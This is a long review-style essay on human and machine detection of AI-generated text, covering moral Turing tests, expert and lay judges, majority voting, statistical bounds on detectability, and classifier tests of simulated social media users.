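*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and universities in Geneva and Paris, tested whether people could tell AI moral reasoning from human moral reasoning. People and two early GPT-3.5 models answered 60 dilemmas and everyday questions with a yes or no and a short justification. Another 153 people judged whether each answer came from a human or an AI, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. They were right 64% of the time with the older model, davinci-002, and 71% with its successor, davinci-003. The successor may have been easier to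 spot because it was more pedantic and often repeated the wording of the question.

Judges took short answers, typos and use of the first person as signs of a human, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typos. Accuracy with a new group of judges fell below 60% but stayed above chance. These judges still treated typos as a human trait, even though the AI's answers now contained about as many as the human ones.

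Judges in the study also said whether they agreed with the answers. In dilemmas where someone must do harm with their own hands, such as pushing a person off a bridge to save five others, judges agreed more with davinci-003 than with people. Yet across both models, they agreed less with answers they believed were AI-written, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues conclude that judges preferred the AI's answers in these dilemmas while denying that an AI had written them. This complicates the claim that unnoticed differences don't matter, because a difference can influence readers who do not recognise where it comes from. A test of only whether judges can tell human answers from AI answers will not reveal that influence.

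Some results for lay judges are weaker than they look. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes another moral Turing test in which around 80% of participants identified the AI's text in more than half of ten pairs of passages. If everyone had guessed on every pair, about 38% would still have done so.

Other lay judges did no better than guessing. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy on AI-written self-descriptions was 50–52%, and a poetry study in which accuracy was 46.6%. These results do not show that no reader could notice a difference. To support that claim, researchers have to test the readers most likely to notice one, so they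 need to know what makes a reader good at this.

### Expertise in the subject

People who know the subject of a text are the obvious candidates to judge whether a human wrote it. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, Maier and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 medical experts with 13 humanities scholars. Each expert received two pairs of German essays on medical topics. In each pair, a medical student had written one essay and GPT-3.5 had written the other with the same title and outline. The experts had a week to decide which was which, without doing extensive research.

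The medical experts judged 31 of 43 pairs correctly (72%) and the humanities scholars 17 of 26 (65%). These are too few decisions to rule out a sizeable advantage for either group. Familiarity with the particular topic did not seem to help, as experts were right on 68% of the pairs on more familiar topics and 72% of the others. This may be because only 3 of the 187 reasons they gave concerned errors of content. Many concerned repetition, wording or a lack of coherence in the argument, which a subject specialist has no obvious advantage in noticing.

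Doru and colleagues had no lay group, so the 70% overall accuracy they found does not show that academics are better than anyone else. They cite a similar study in which 140 college instructors compared essays from a psychology course and were also right 70% of the time. Knowing the topic did not significantly help those instructors either.

Ramos found that many specialists performed closer to chance. Oral surgeons correctly classified 54% of full-length manuscripts in their field, members of a medical school admissions committee 56% of personal statements, and security professionals 57% of phishing material. Mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from advice by other experts. In one study, 20 English-language instructors had an estimated 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations into Arabic, the same kind of mistake made by the interrogators who preferred GPT-4.5.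 Some specialists did much better, such as two raters of applications to a physical therapy course who reached 97% and 99%, but two raters are weak evidence about specialists in general.

Knowledge of the subject may help more when the judge can ask questions. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A climber who only reads a finished text can't ask about these subjects and can judge how it handles them only if the text mentions them.

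Judges may also know the person a model is imitating. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's messages and asked 20 of the author's friends and colleagues to pick out the author in a live chat. Thirteen chose correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing. The rules banned personal questions that would have given the answer away, so the judges could not use much of what they knew about the author. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study in which acquaintances compared possible replies from a volunteer and from AI imitations. The imitations failed to fool the acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

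### Expertise in writing

The humanities scholars in the medical-essay study did not benefit noticeably from their experience with writing, though people who study or practise writing might be expected to notice style, which most judges say they rely on. The scholars even rated ChatGPT's language above the students'.

Trained creative writers notice things that other readers miss, at least in some AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), college-educated general readers and readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), a postgraduate degree in creative writing, compared AI passages with passages by expert human writers without knowing which was which. When the AI had only a prompt, the MFA readers clearly preferred the human writing. When the AI had been fine-tuned on an author's books, both groups tended to prefer the AI writing. The estimated chance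 that an MFA reader would choose the fine-tuned AI's writing was 74% for faithfulness to the author's style and 58% for quality.

These are preferences, and a reader can prefer a passage while knowing that an AI wrote it, but they still suggest how training in writing helps. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), found that fine-tuning cut the gap between expert and lay preferences on writing quality from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. It suggests that the experts had been reacting to clichés, awkward phrases and excessive ornament, which fine-tuning removed. If so, the experts were good at spotting bad writing, which helped them only while the AI wrote badly.

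### Expertise in how AI writes

The most accurate human judges in these studies are people who often use language models to write. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first had five freelancers judge 60 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half for the same titles and subtitles. Four freelancers, who either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, did little better than chance. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect.

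The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's, and all four did well on the same articles. This is stronger evidence than picking out the top scorers afterwards, because the researchers had predicted from these people's experience that they would be accurate.

| | Four non-experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles judged AI | 57% | 93% |
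| Human articles judged AI | 52% | 3% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

These averages correspond to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.1 for the non-experts and 3.3 for the experts, but the non-experts were almost as confident. They distrusted any fancy word or neutral tone, and they thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically. The experts knew which words GPT-4o overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and knew that people make more grammatical errors than AI does. The experts received no training for the task and no feedback on their answers.

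Other studies seem to contradict this result. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models predicted accuracy. In the medical-essay study, experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference, though only 7 of the 35 experts claimed more than a little. But the studies asked about different kinds of experience. In the freelance study, non-experts who used language models only for other things did as poorly as those who avoided them, which suggests that general familiarity is not enough. Someone who edits AI drafts for a living reads a lot of AI prose closely and knows where it came from. An article of several hundred words also offers more evidence than a few chat messages from a model playing a character.

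Feedback can teach some of this knowledge. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of texts and tried to tell the human text from the AI one. Participants who were told after each pair whether they had been right became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Many participants started with wrong ideas about AI text, such as that its style would be rigid. Training does not always help much. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study of GPT-3 in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

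The evidence links accuracy more closely to knowing how AI writes than to the other two kinds of expertise. That evidence is strong for a few people but thin for everyone else, because it comes largely from five freelancers reading edited American prose. The models tested date from 2024, and AI writing has changed since. The freelancers' knowledge could also go out of date quickly. One of the five had done well until Russell and colleagues switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and then caught only 17% of its articles. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, much as the Finnish judges had.

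### What pooling experts' votes adds

Russell and colleagues then tested the same five experts on articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased GPT-4o articles, and o1-pro articles written with and without instructions to avoid the experts' known clues. The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of all 300 articles, human and AI. Individually, the experts caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles. Most did well, but none was as reliable as the vote.

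A vote helps when judges make different mistakes. If five judges each have a probability $p$ of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If five independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote will be right 99% of the time. If they are each right 70% of the time, the vote will be right 84% of the time. Voting doesn't help when judges are guessing, and it lowers accuracy when they are usually wrong. Interrogators correctly identified the human in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. A majority vote among five independent judges with that accuracy would be right 13% of the time.

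The five experts made different mistakes because they looked for different things. One noticed the names that AI gives to invented people, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles. Another checked whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third concentrated on the article's flow and details. Of the o1-pro articles written to avoid known clues, one expert caught none and the other four caught between 87% and 100%. The average was 74%, but the experts' vote caught all 30. In the same batch, one expert wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles, but the vote flagged none.

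The vote's single error came when the three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few of those clues in one o1-pro article and outvoted the other two. A panel whose members all learned the same list of clues would make this kind of error more often, so it is more useful to add judges with different habits than judges who think alike.

Russell and colleagues also compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o. With the guidebook and instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4o caught 78% of the AI articles but only 3% of those written to avoid the clues, and it wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. The experts could evidently recognise more than they had written down. Their judgment was expensive, at $2 per reader for each article, or $10 for a five-person verdict. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught the same share of the AI articles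 as the five-person verdict in one of its modes (99.3%) and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones.

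## The view that a trained classifier should decide

Some researchers see little reason to use people as judges if a commercial detector can match a panel of five experts for much less money. Pagan and colleagues make this argument for social science, where language models now stand in for people in simulated online debates. They propose using a trained classifier instead. They consider human judgments subjective, hard to collect in large numbers and too lenient, because readers routinely overlook small differences in language and emotion.

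### The case against relying on readers

Human verdicts can be inconsistent as well as inaccurate. The annotators who judged the simulated users in *PersonaForge* had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the kappa score for more than two judges) of −0.04, which means they agreed slightly less than chance would produce. They were therefore not relying on a shared clue, even a misleading one. Studies with people also tend to be small. *SWE-Together* collected 312 judgments, too few to estimate the annotators' accuracy more precisely than between 48% and 60%.

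Readers may also do equally badly with weak and strong models. In *Can Humans Tell?*, participants could not reliably pick out news text by any of six language models, including some small ones with 7 billion parameters. If judges accept the outputs of both an old simulator and a new one as human, a developer can't use their judgments to tell whether the new one is better.

Classifiers can do better than people on the same material. After Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT on the conversations from their study, it was right far more often than the people who had questioned the witnesses live.

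Software is also far cheaper than experts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that judging 1,000 documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with the detector Pangram. Having five experts judge them would cost $10,000 at the rates Russell and colleagues paid.

### What accuracy on unseen texts proves

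Suppose that people and a chatbot each end a customer-service chat in one of three ways. The shares are invented.

| Last message | People | Chatbot | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thanks" | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| "Thank you so much for all your help!" | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| No reply | 40% | 10% | 10% |

A judge who knew these shares would answer "AI" to the long thank-you and "human" to the other two messages. That is right for 90% of the people and 60% of the chatbot's chats, or 75% overall if the two are equally common. No method could beat 75%, because some people write the long message and the chatbot sometimes doesn't. The smaller share for each message, summed over the three messages, is 50%, and this overlap causes all the mistakes.

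Total variation distance (TV) measures how much of the two distributions does not overlap:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P_H(x) - P_A(x)|$$

Here $P_H(x)$ and $P_A(x)$ are the probabilities that a person and the AI produce the text $x$. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. In the example it is 0.5. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the general rule. The best guess for any text is the source more likely to produce it, so every mistake comes from the less likely source. Adding up the mistakes over all possible texts, with human and AI texts equally common, gives

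$$\text{best possible accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

Nobody can calculate TV for real writing, because that would require listing every possible text with its probabilities. But no classifier can beat the best possible accuracy, so by the same rule, if a classifier's true accuracy is $a$, TV must be at least $2a - 1$. An accuracy of 80% on unseen texts therefore shows a TV of at least 0.6, subject to sampling error. The texts must be unseen because a classifier can memorise the labels of its training texts.

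An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that human and AI conversations are indistinguishable, because another classifier may still separate them. Hager and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier, based only on how often witnesses used each word. Its accuracy was 47%, while DistilBERT separated most of the conversations.

The accuracy of human judges sets a minimum for TV in the same way. The argument for classifiers is that they are trained to find whatever separates the two sources in this particular material, whereas readers rely on expectations they already have. A classifier will therefore usually find more differences and give a higher minimum.

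When judges see pairs, the calculation changes. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on a score called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher "AI" score than a random human text, so it equals the detector's accuracy at picking the AI text from a pair. Their limit is

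$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$$

| TV | Best accuracy on single texts | Upper limit on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 59.5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99.5% |

Pairs are easier to classify, so a given accuracy on pairs guarantees a smaller TV. An accuracy of 80%, for example, guarantees a TV of only about 0.37. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded from their limit that as AI text becomes more like human text, TV shrinks, and even the best possible detector will eventually do little better than guessing.

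### Classifier two-sample tests

Training a classifier to compare two collections is older than chatbots. Statisticians call it a classifier two-sample test, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, recommended it for judging the output of image generators. It has five steps:

1. Label every item in one sample 0 and every item in the other 1.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a test set.
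3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how often guessing would produce an accuracy at least that high.

The last step is easy because the accuracy of guessing follows a known distribution, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test items. With 100 items the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so 58% could easily be luck. With 10,000 it is half a point, so 52% would be convincing.

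With a small test set, the method can also miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the probability of detecting one. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55% and the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability is about 26% with 100 test items and 94% with 1,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small data sets because items used for training can't also be used for testing.

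Researchers can also inspect the classifier afterwards. The items it labelled most confidently show where the two samples differ most, and the features with the greatest weight suggest why.

### Many messages from one source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived but point out that it applies to one text at a time. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts.

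Suppose a classifier labels 55% of individual messages correctly, and it classifies an account by majority vote over many of its messages. If the classifier's errors are independent, this works like a vote by a panel of experts, with each message taking the place of a judge.

| Messages | Majority vote correct | Minimum TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 25 | 69% | 0.38 |
| 101 | 84% | 0.69 |
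| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.998 or more |

The last column applies the accuracy bound to whole batches of messages. An AI whose single messages are close to human ones can still be far from human over a hundred messages, so a reported distance between human and AI text is incomplete unless it includes how much text was compared.

A majority vote also discards information, because it counts confident and doubtful verdicts equally. The ideal detector in Chakraborty and colleagues' analysis instead combines the exact probabilities of all the messages. The number of messages it needs grows as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, so halving the TV of single messages roughly quadruples the number.

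However, a classifier's errors are rarely independent. A person who writes stiffly will look like an AI in message after message. In the extreme case, a classifier could be right about every message from 55% of accounts and wrong about every message from the others. A vote over 101 messages would then be right only 55% of the time. Real accounts probably fall between this case and full independence, so the percentages in the table are optimistic.

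Small, consistent differences between simulated and human replies matter most to researchers who use simulated people in bulk. A reader is unlikely to notice that one simulated reply is slightly too polite, but a study that averages 10,000 such replies will carry the extra politeness into its results.

### How the classifiers work

Token-probability detectors use a language model as a measuring instrument. The model goes through the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates how probable each token was, given the ones before it. Many of these detectors summarise the result as perplexity:

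$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Language models tend to write probable tokens, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.91 with perplexity alone on answers by ChatGPT and the small model Mistral-7B.

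Such a detector needs no examples from the witness it is judging, but it can mistake a person who writes predictably for an AI. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human to the detectors. Those detectors are old, but the experiment shows that a real statistical signal can have more than one cause.

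Token-probability detectors also need enough text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that these detectors add up evidence token by token. The scores of human texts vary more as the texts get shorter, so a threshold that works for essays can flag many short human messages. The paper proposes that detectors return "not enough text" below a certain length.

Some classifiers trained on the material, such as BERT, take the text itself as input, while others use measurements such as sentence length and word variety. Baidya and colleagues trained five BERT-type models, each of which reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on new texts from the collection it was trained on. A classifier based on more than 60 measurements did about as well. All five BERT-type models did worse on the other collection, which had a different AI writer and different topics.

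This weakness matters less in an inverted Turing test than in a classroom, because an experimenter can train the classifier on output from the system being tested, while a teacher doesn't know which model a student may have used.

The two uses also require different standards of proof. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports classifiers that correctly labelled 95% of unseen British paragraphs and 97% of Swedish ones, which is strong evidence that the human and AI paragraphs differ. But the British classifier flagged 6.2% of the human paragraphs as AI-generated, which would be a serious problem for anyone trying to catch individual politicians. In a similar example from Schnell, a detector correctly labels 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays. If only 1% of all essays are AI-written, then just 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written.

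LLM judges, which have no training for the task, lagged behind trained classifiers until recently. The best in Baidya and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o-mini, reached an AUROC of 0.909. Desai and colleagues then gave 72 models the same instructions and one document at a time. On a sample that included texts mixing human and AI work, GPT-4o identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

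The best language models now match the best trained detectors on texts written entirely by people or entirely by AI. In Desai and colleagues' full collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram both caught 97% of the AI texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. The models may have seen some of these texts in training, but their accuracy on 200 stories from after their training ended was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction.

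These results weaken the case for training a classifier to judge long texts, since the documents averaged 751 words. They are less informative about short messages or an AI that adopts a persona. In Hager and colleagues' chat transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 found the human in 95.8% of pairs when the AI witness had no persona but only 59% when it had one. The persona made little difference to GPTZero's accuracy. Opus 4.6 is older than the best judges in Desai and colleagues' comparison, so the gap may have narrowed since.

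### The Computational Turing Test

Pagan and colleagues' experiment is the fullest attempt to replace readers with a classifier. They took real replies from three platforms, with 20 replies for each user:

- 250 users of X
- 492 users of r/politics, a Reddit forum
- 59 "users" of Bluesky, each in fact a cluster of similar accounts

Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then wrote a one-sentence reply to each post, imitating the user who had actually replied. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B.

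The researchers tried five configurations, each adding something to the one before:

1. a plain request for a reply
2. a description of the user's interests and style, written by GPT-4o
3. ten of the user's earlier replies as examples
4. relevant earlier posts by the user
5. fine-tuning, or further training, on replies from the platform

They then measured detectability, BERT's accuracy on unseen replies, for each combination of model, platform and configuration.

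Describing the user made almost no difference and sometimes made replies easier to detect. The examples lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made several instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, harder to detect, but it often made base models, which lack that training, easier to detect. The base models were the hardest to detect overall, and the 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

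In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B write replies on X in German and English. The fine-tuned version was harder to detect than the prompted one in both languages. This is compatible with Pagan and colleagues' results, despite the apparent disagreement about fine-tuning, because the model was instruction-tuned, and fine-tuning tended to help such models in Pagan and colleagues' experiment.

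In the last stage, Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 candidate replies, then picked either the one a separate classifier rated most likely to pass as human or the one closest in meaning to the real user's reply. Picking the most human-looking reply usually lowered BERT's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points, but never to 50%.

The paper gives several accuracy figures, which look contradictory until one separates the conditions:

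| Condition | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| User description only, all models | 85% or more |
| Best configuration, base models | mostly 75–85% |
| Best configuration, most human-looking of 20 replies | usually 5–10 points lower |

The paper's headline figure of 70–80% fits the later rows best, so it describes AI replies after considerable effort to disguise them. Even 70% implies a TV of at least 0.4 for single sentences, and the 85% for ordinary persona prompts implies at least 0.7. Many simulations use such prompts without any of the later steps.

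Pagan and colleagues also measured how close the AI replies were in meaning to the real ones. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between the AI reply's list and the real reply's list, which is 1 for the closest possible match and around 0 for unrelated texts. The table shows the median similarity.

| Platform | User description only | Most human-looking of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
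|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Replies that were harder to detect were further from what the users really said. Pagan and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between sounding human and meaning what humans mean, but their results look more like evidence of two separate goals than of a conflict between them. The two selection methods picked the same reply only 5–10% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance, so the reply that sounds most human is seldom the one closest in meaning. But choosing the reply closest in meaning generally made replies no easier to detect than they were without selection, and sometimes made them harder to detect.

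A low similarity is also hard to interpret, because two people who answer the same post rarely say the same thing. The drop in similarity matters most to a researcher who wants to predict a particular person's reply. If the goal is a realistic crowd, it matters more whether the AI replies as a group cover the same opinions and emotions as the human replies. The best configurations improved a great deal on this measure, especially on X, although differences in emotional tone remained.

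### Newer models as imitators

Pagan and colleagues' small models are a poor guide to what the best systems can do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 user simulators, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used real conversations in which people had asked a chatbot for help, 5,000 with coding and 5,000 with writing. A language model inferred each person's goal, and each simulator then pursued that goal in a new conversation.

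Mehri and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real users from simulated ones, using descriptions of each user's behavior rather than the conversations themselves. A language model wrote the descriptions, which included how users made requests, reacted to answers, gave background and expressed themselves. The researchers then turned the descriptions into lists of numbers and fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Its accuracy on unseen examples ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator and task.

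Even the lowest of these figures implies a TV of at least 0.82. This bound also applies to the original conversations because, as Schnell notes, a cruder summary can lose information that separates two sources but cannot create it.

One weakness of the comparison is that the simulated users all talked to a recent assistant, Qwen3.5-122B, whereas the real users had talked to earlier ones. People and simulators may have behaved differently partly because they were replying to different messages, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced too many greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks, and too few of the terse, bossy messages that real users send.

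*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar result for an even newer model, Claude Opus 5. When Opus 5 simulated users, a judge's accuracy was 42.3 points away from chance. Yet it scored 3.92 out of 5 for similarity of writing style, higher than a small, specially trained simulator that was slightly harder to detect. Matching the obvious features of a person's style is evidently not enough to make a conversation hard to tell from a real one.

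These results make the near-chance scores of human annotators less reassuring. *SWE-Together* and *PersonaForge* used other simulators and other tasks, so their simulated users may have been more lifelike. But neither paper's result rules out a gap as large as the one Mehri and colleagues found, since a person reading a handful of transcripts is unlikely to notice that a simulator says thank you too often.

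### The objection that classifiers rely on trivial traces

A classifier uses anything that separates the two collections, including differences unrelated to how people and AI write. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports that, on three collections of scientific text, a classifier given only the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes reached an AUROC between 0.943 and 0.997. These differences came from how the documents were collected.

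Length can mislead a classifier in the same way. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) describes a detector for Kazakh that wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts as AI. The detector had learned to associate short texts with AI, and retraining it with the human texts trimmed to the lengths of the AI texts, and with more short excerpts of both kinds, lowered the rate to 13.2%.

The objection applies to the Computational Turing Test too. The prompts asked for one-sentence replies, but the people had no such limit. Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on measurable features. Among the most useful were word count on Bluesky and Reddit, and the numbers of hashtags and emojis on X. Some of BERT's success with persona prompts may therefore come from differences that a better prompt would remove. In the best configurations, average word length and toxicity (how abusive a reply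 is) became more important, and differences in these are harder to attribute to the set-up.

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on trivial traces such as length or formatting. Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length, and their classifiers still reached an AUROC of 0.994 or more. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* advises against checking length alone, since it found length to be a problem in only two of its collections. It also ran a separate classifier on formatting features. In two collections of scientific abstracts, formatting was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.52–0.55, but the words separated human from AI text almost perfectly because average word length differed, which the paper counts as a real difference in style.

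Mehri and colleagues' method avoids most surface traces, such as punctuation, because its classifier receives a description of the user's behaviour. They also compared real users with other real users who had similar goals. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the gap between the two groups of people was 0.028 for coding, compared with 0.246 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A method that found accidental differences between any two collections would also have separated the two groups of people.

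Whether a trace is trivial also depends on the purpose of the simulation. If simulated customers write messages three times as long as real ones, a classifier that uses only length has still found a fault that matters to a company using the simulation to train its staff. But if the real messages are short only because the company's database cut them off, the classifier has found a fault in the data.

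## What it means when judges cannot tell

When a judge is right only about half the time, someone who thinks readers should decide could take this as proof that the AI's outputs are good enough, while someone who prefers trained classifiers would suspect that the judge missed something. The score alone can't settle the argument, because an accuracy near 50% has at least three possible explanations:

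1. The human and AI outputs do not differ, so no judge could separate them.
2. The outputs differ, but the judge overlooks the differences or misreads them.
3. The judge can separate the outputs to some extent, but the experiment was too small to show it.

When judges cannot tell AI outputs from human ones, there may be too few verdicts to reveal a difference, and collecting more from the same judges addresses this. The judges may also have missed a difference that others would notice, which can be tested by giving the same outputs to a different judge. If any judge does reliably better than chance, those outputs are distinguishable from human ones, but no number of failures can prove that they are indistinguishable.

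### Separating the text from the judge

Zhao and colleagues designed an experiment to tell the first two explanations apart. They distinguish three levels:

- Encoding is the information about its source that a text contains.
- Readout is the judge's use of that information to reach a verdict.
- Meta-readout is the judge's ability to report which features of the text led to the verdict.

If human and AI answers follow the same distribution, encoding has failed. The answers carry no information about whether a human or an AI wrote them, so every judge will be at chance. If the distributions differ and a judge is still at chance, readout has failed, meaning that the judge did not detect the difference.

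The answers came from the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about something like a lie or an ironic remark and explain what a character was thinking or doing. Zhao and colleagues paired 119 human answers with answers by GPT-4, and another 120 with answers by GPT-5. They used only answers that earned full marks, because mistakes would have shown which answers were human. In the first set, 295 of 400 human answers were fully correct, compared with 119 of 120 from GPT-4. The models were not told to imitate a person.

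Each of the 3,824 human judges saw one pair. Half had to pick the human answer, and half the AI answer. GPT-4 judged the pairs with GPT-4 answers, and GPT-5 judged those with GPT-5 answers. The models gave as many verdicts as the people did.

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and emotional language. They chose the features from the reasons judges gave for their verdicts. A logistic regression on the differences between the two answers in each pair correctly identified the human one in 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, and the best remaining clues were their denser punctuation and, again, their lack of typos.

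Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they tested the regression on held-out pairs. If they tested it on the same pairs they used to fit it, the percentages are somewhat too high, but overfitting could not account for most of the result. A regression with 12 features, fitted to random labels for 120 pairs, would typically get only 60–65% of them right.

The judges' sensitivity varied far more than the regression's accuracy:

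| Judge | AI answers by | $d'$ when picking the AI | $d'$ when picking the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

A $d'$ score of 2 is better than it looks here, because even a perfect judge could score only about 2.56. Zhao and colleagues calculated $d'$ separately for each pair, from only four verdicts for each order of the answers, and the correction for extreme values limits the score when there are so few verdicts. By a rough conversion, people were right 77% and 72% of the time with GPT-4's answers, and 65% and 55% of the time with GPT-5's. GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time.

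People who had to pick the human over GPT-5 therefore performed close to chance, although their $d'$ was still reliably above zero. GPT-5 separated the same pairs very well without any labelled examples, which shows that the answers differed and makes the doubt about the regression less important. GPT-5 was judging its own answers, which raises Watt's worry about "special direct access", but it was given only the text, so whatever it detected must have been in the text.

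### A judge who is wrong in both directions

When a pair contains one AI answer and one human answer, identifying one also identifies the other, so asking which is AI should be as hard as asking which is human. But people did better when asked to pick the AI, and for GPT-4 the wording of the question reversed the result.

Zhao and colleagues traced this reversal with a second set of regressions, which predicted each judge's choices from the same 12 features. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both tasks, which was usually right when it had to pick the AI and usually wrong when it had to pick the human.

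GPT-4 was responding strongly to the most informative feature in the text, but a study that asked both questions equally often and reported a single accuracy would have put it at about 47%, which looks like guessing. A group of people could also average 50% without anyone guessing, if half of them took typos as a sign of a human and the other half took them as a sign of AI.

A researcher can check whether judges are guessing at random by testing whether features of the texts predict the verdicts, because random guesses would not depend on the texts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, text features predicted the verdicts for every type of judge and both questions.

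### Why people did worse with GPT-5

The regression that identifies the source gives each feature $i$ a weight $e_i$, and the regression that predicts a judge's choices gives it a weight $r_i$. Zhao and colleagues compare the two sets of weights in two ways:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i |e_i|\,|r_i|}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, r_i}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

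Overlap runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a judge relies on the informative features. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and also depends on whether the judge interprets those features correctly. When picking the human, GPT-4 scored 0.84 for overlap and −0.76 for alignment, so it relied on the informative features but interpreted them backwards.

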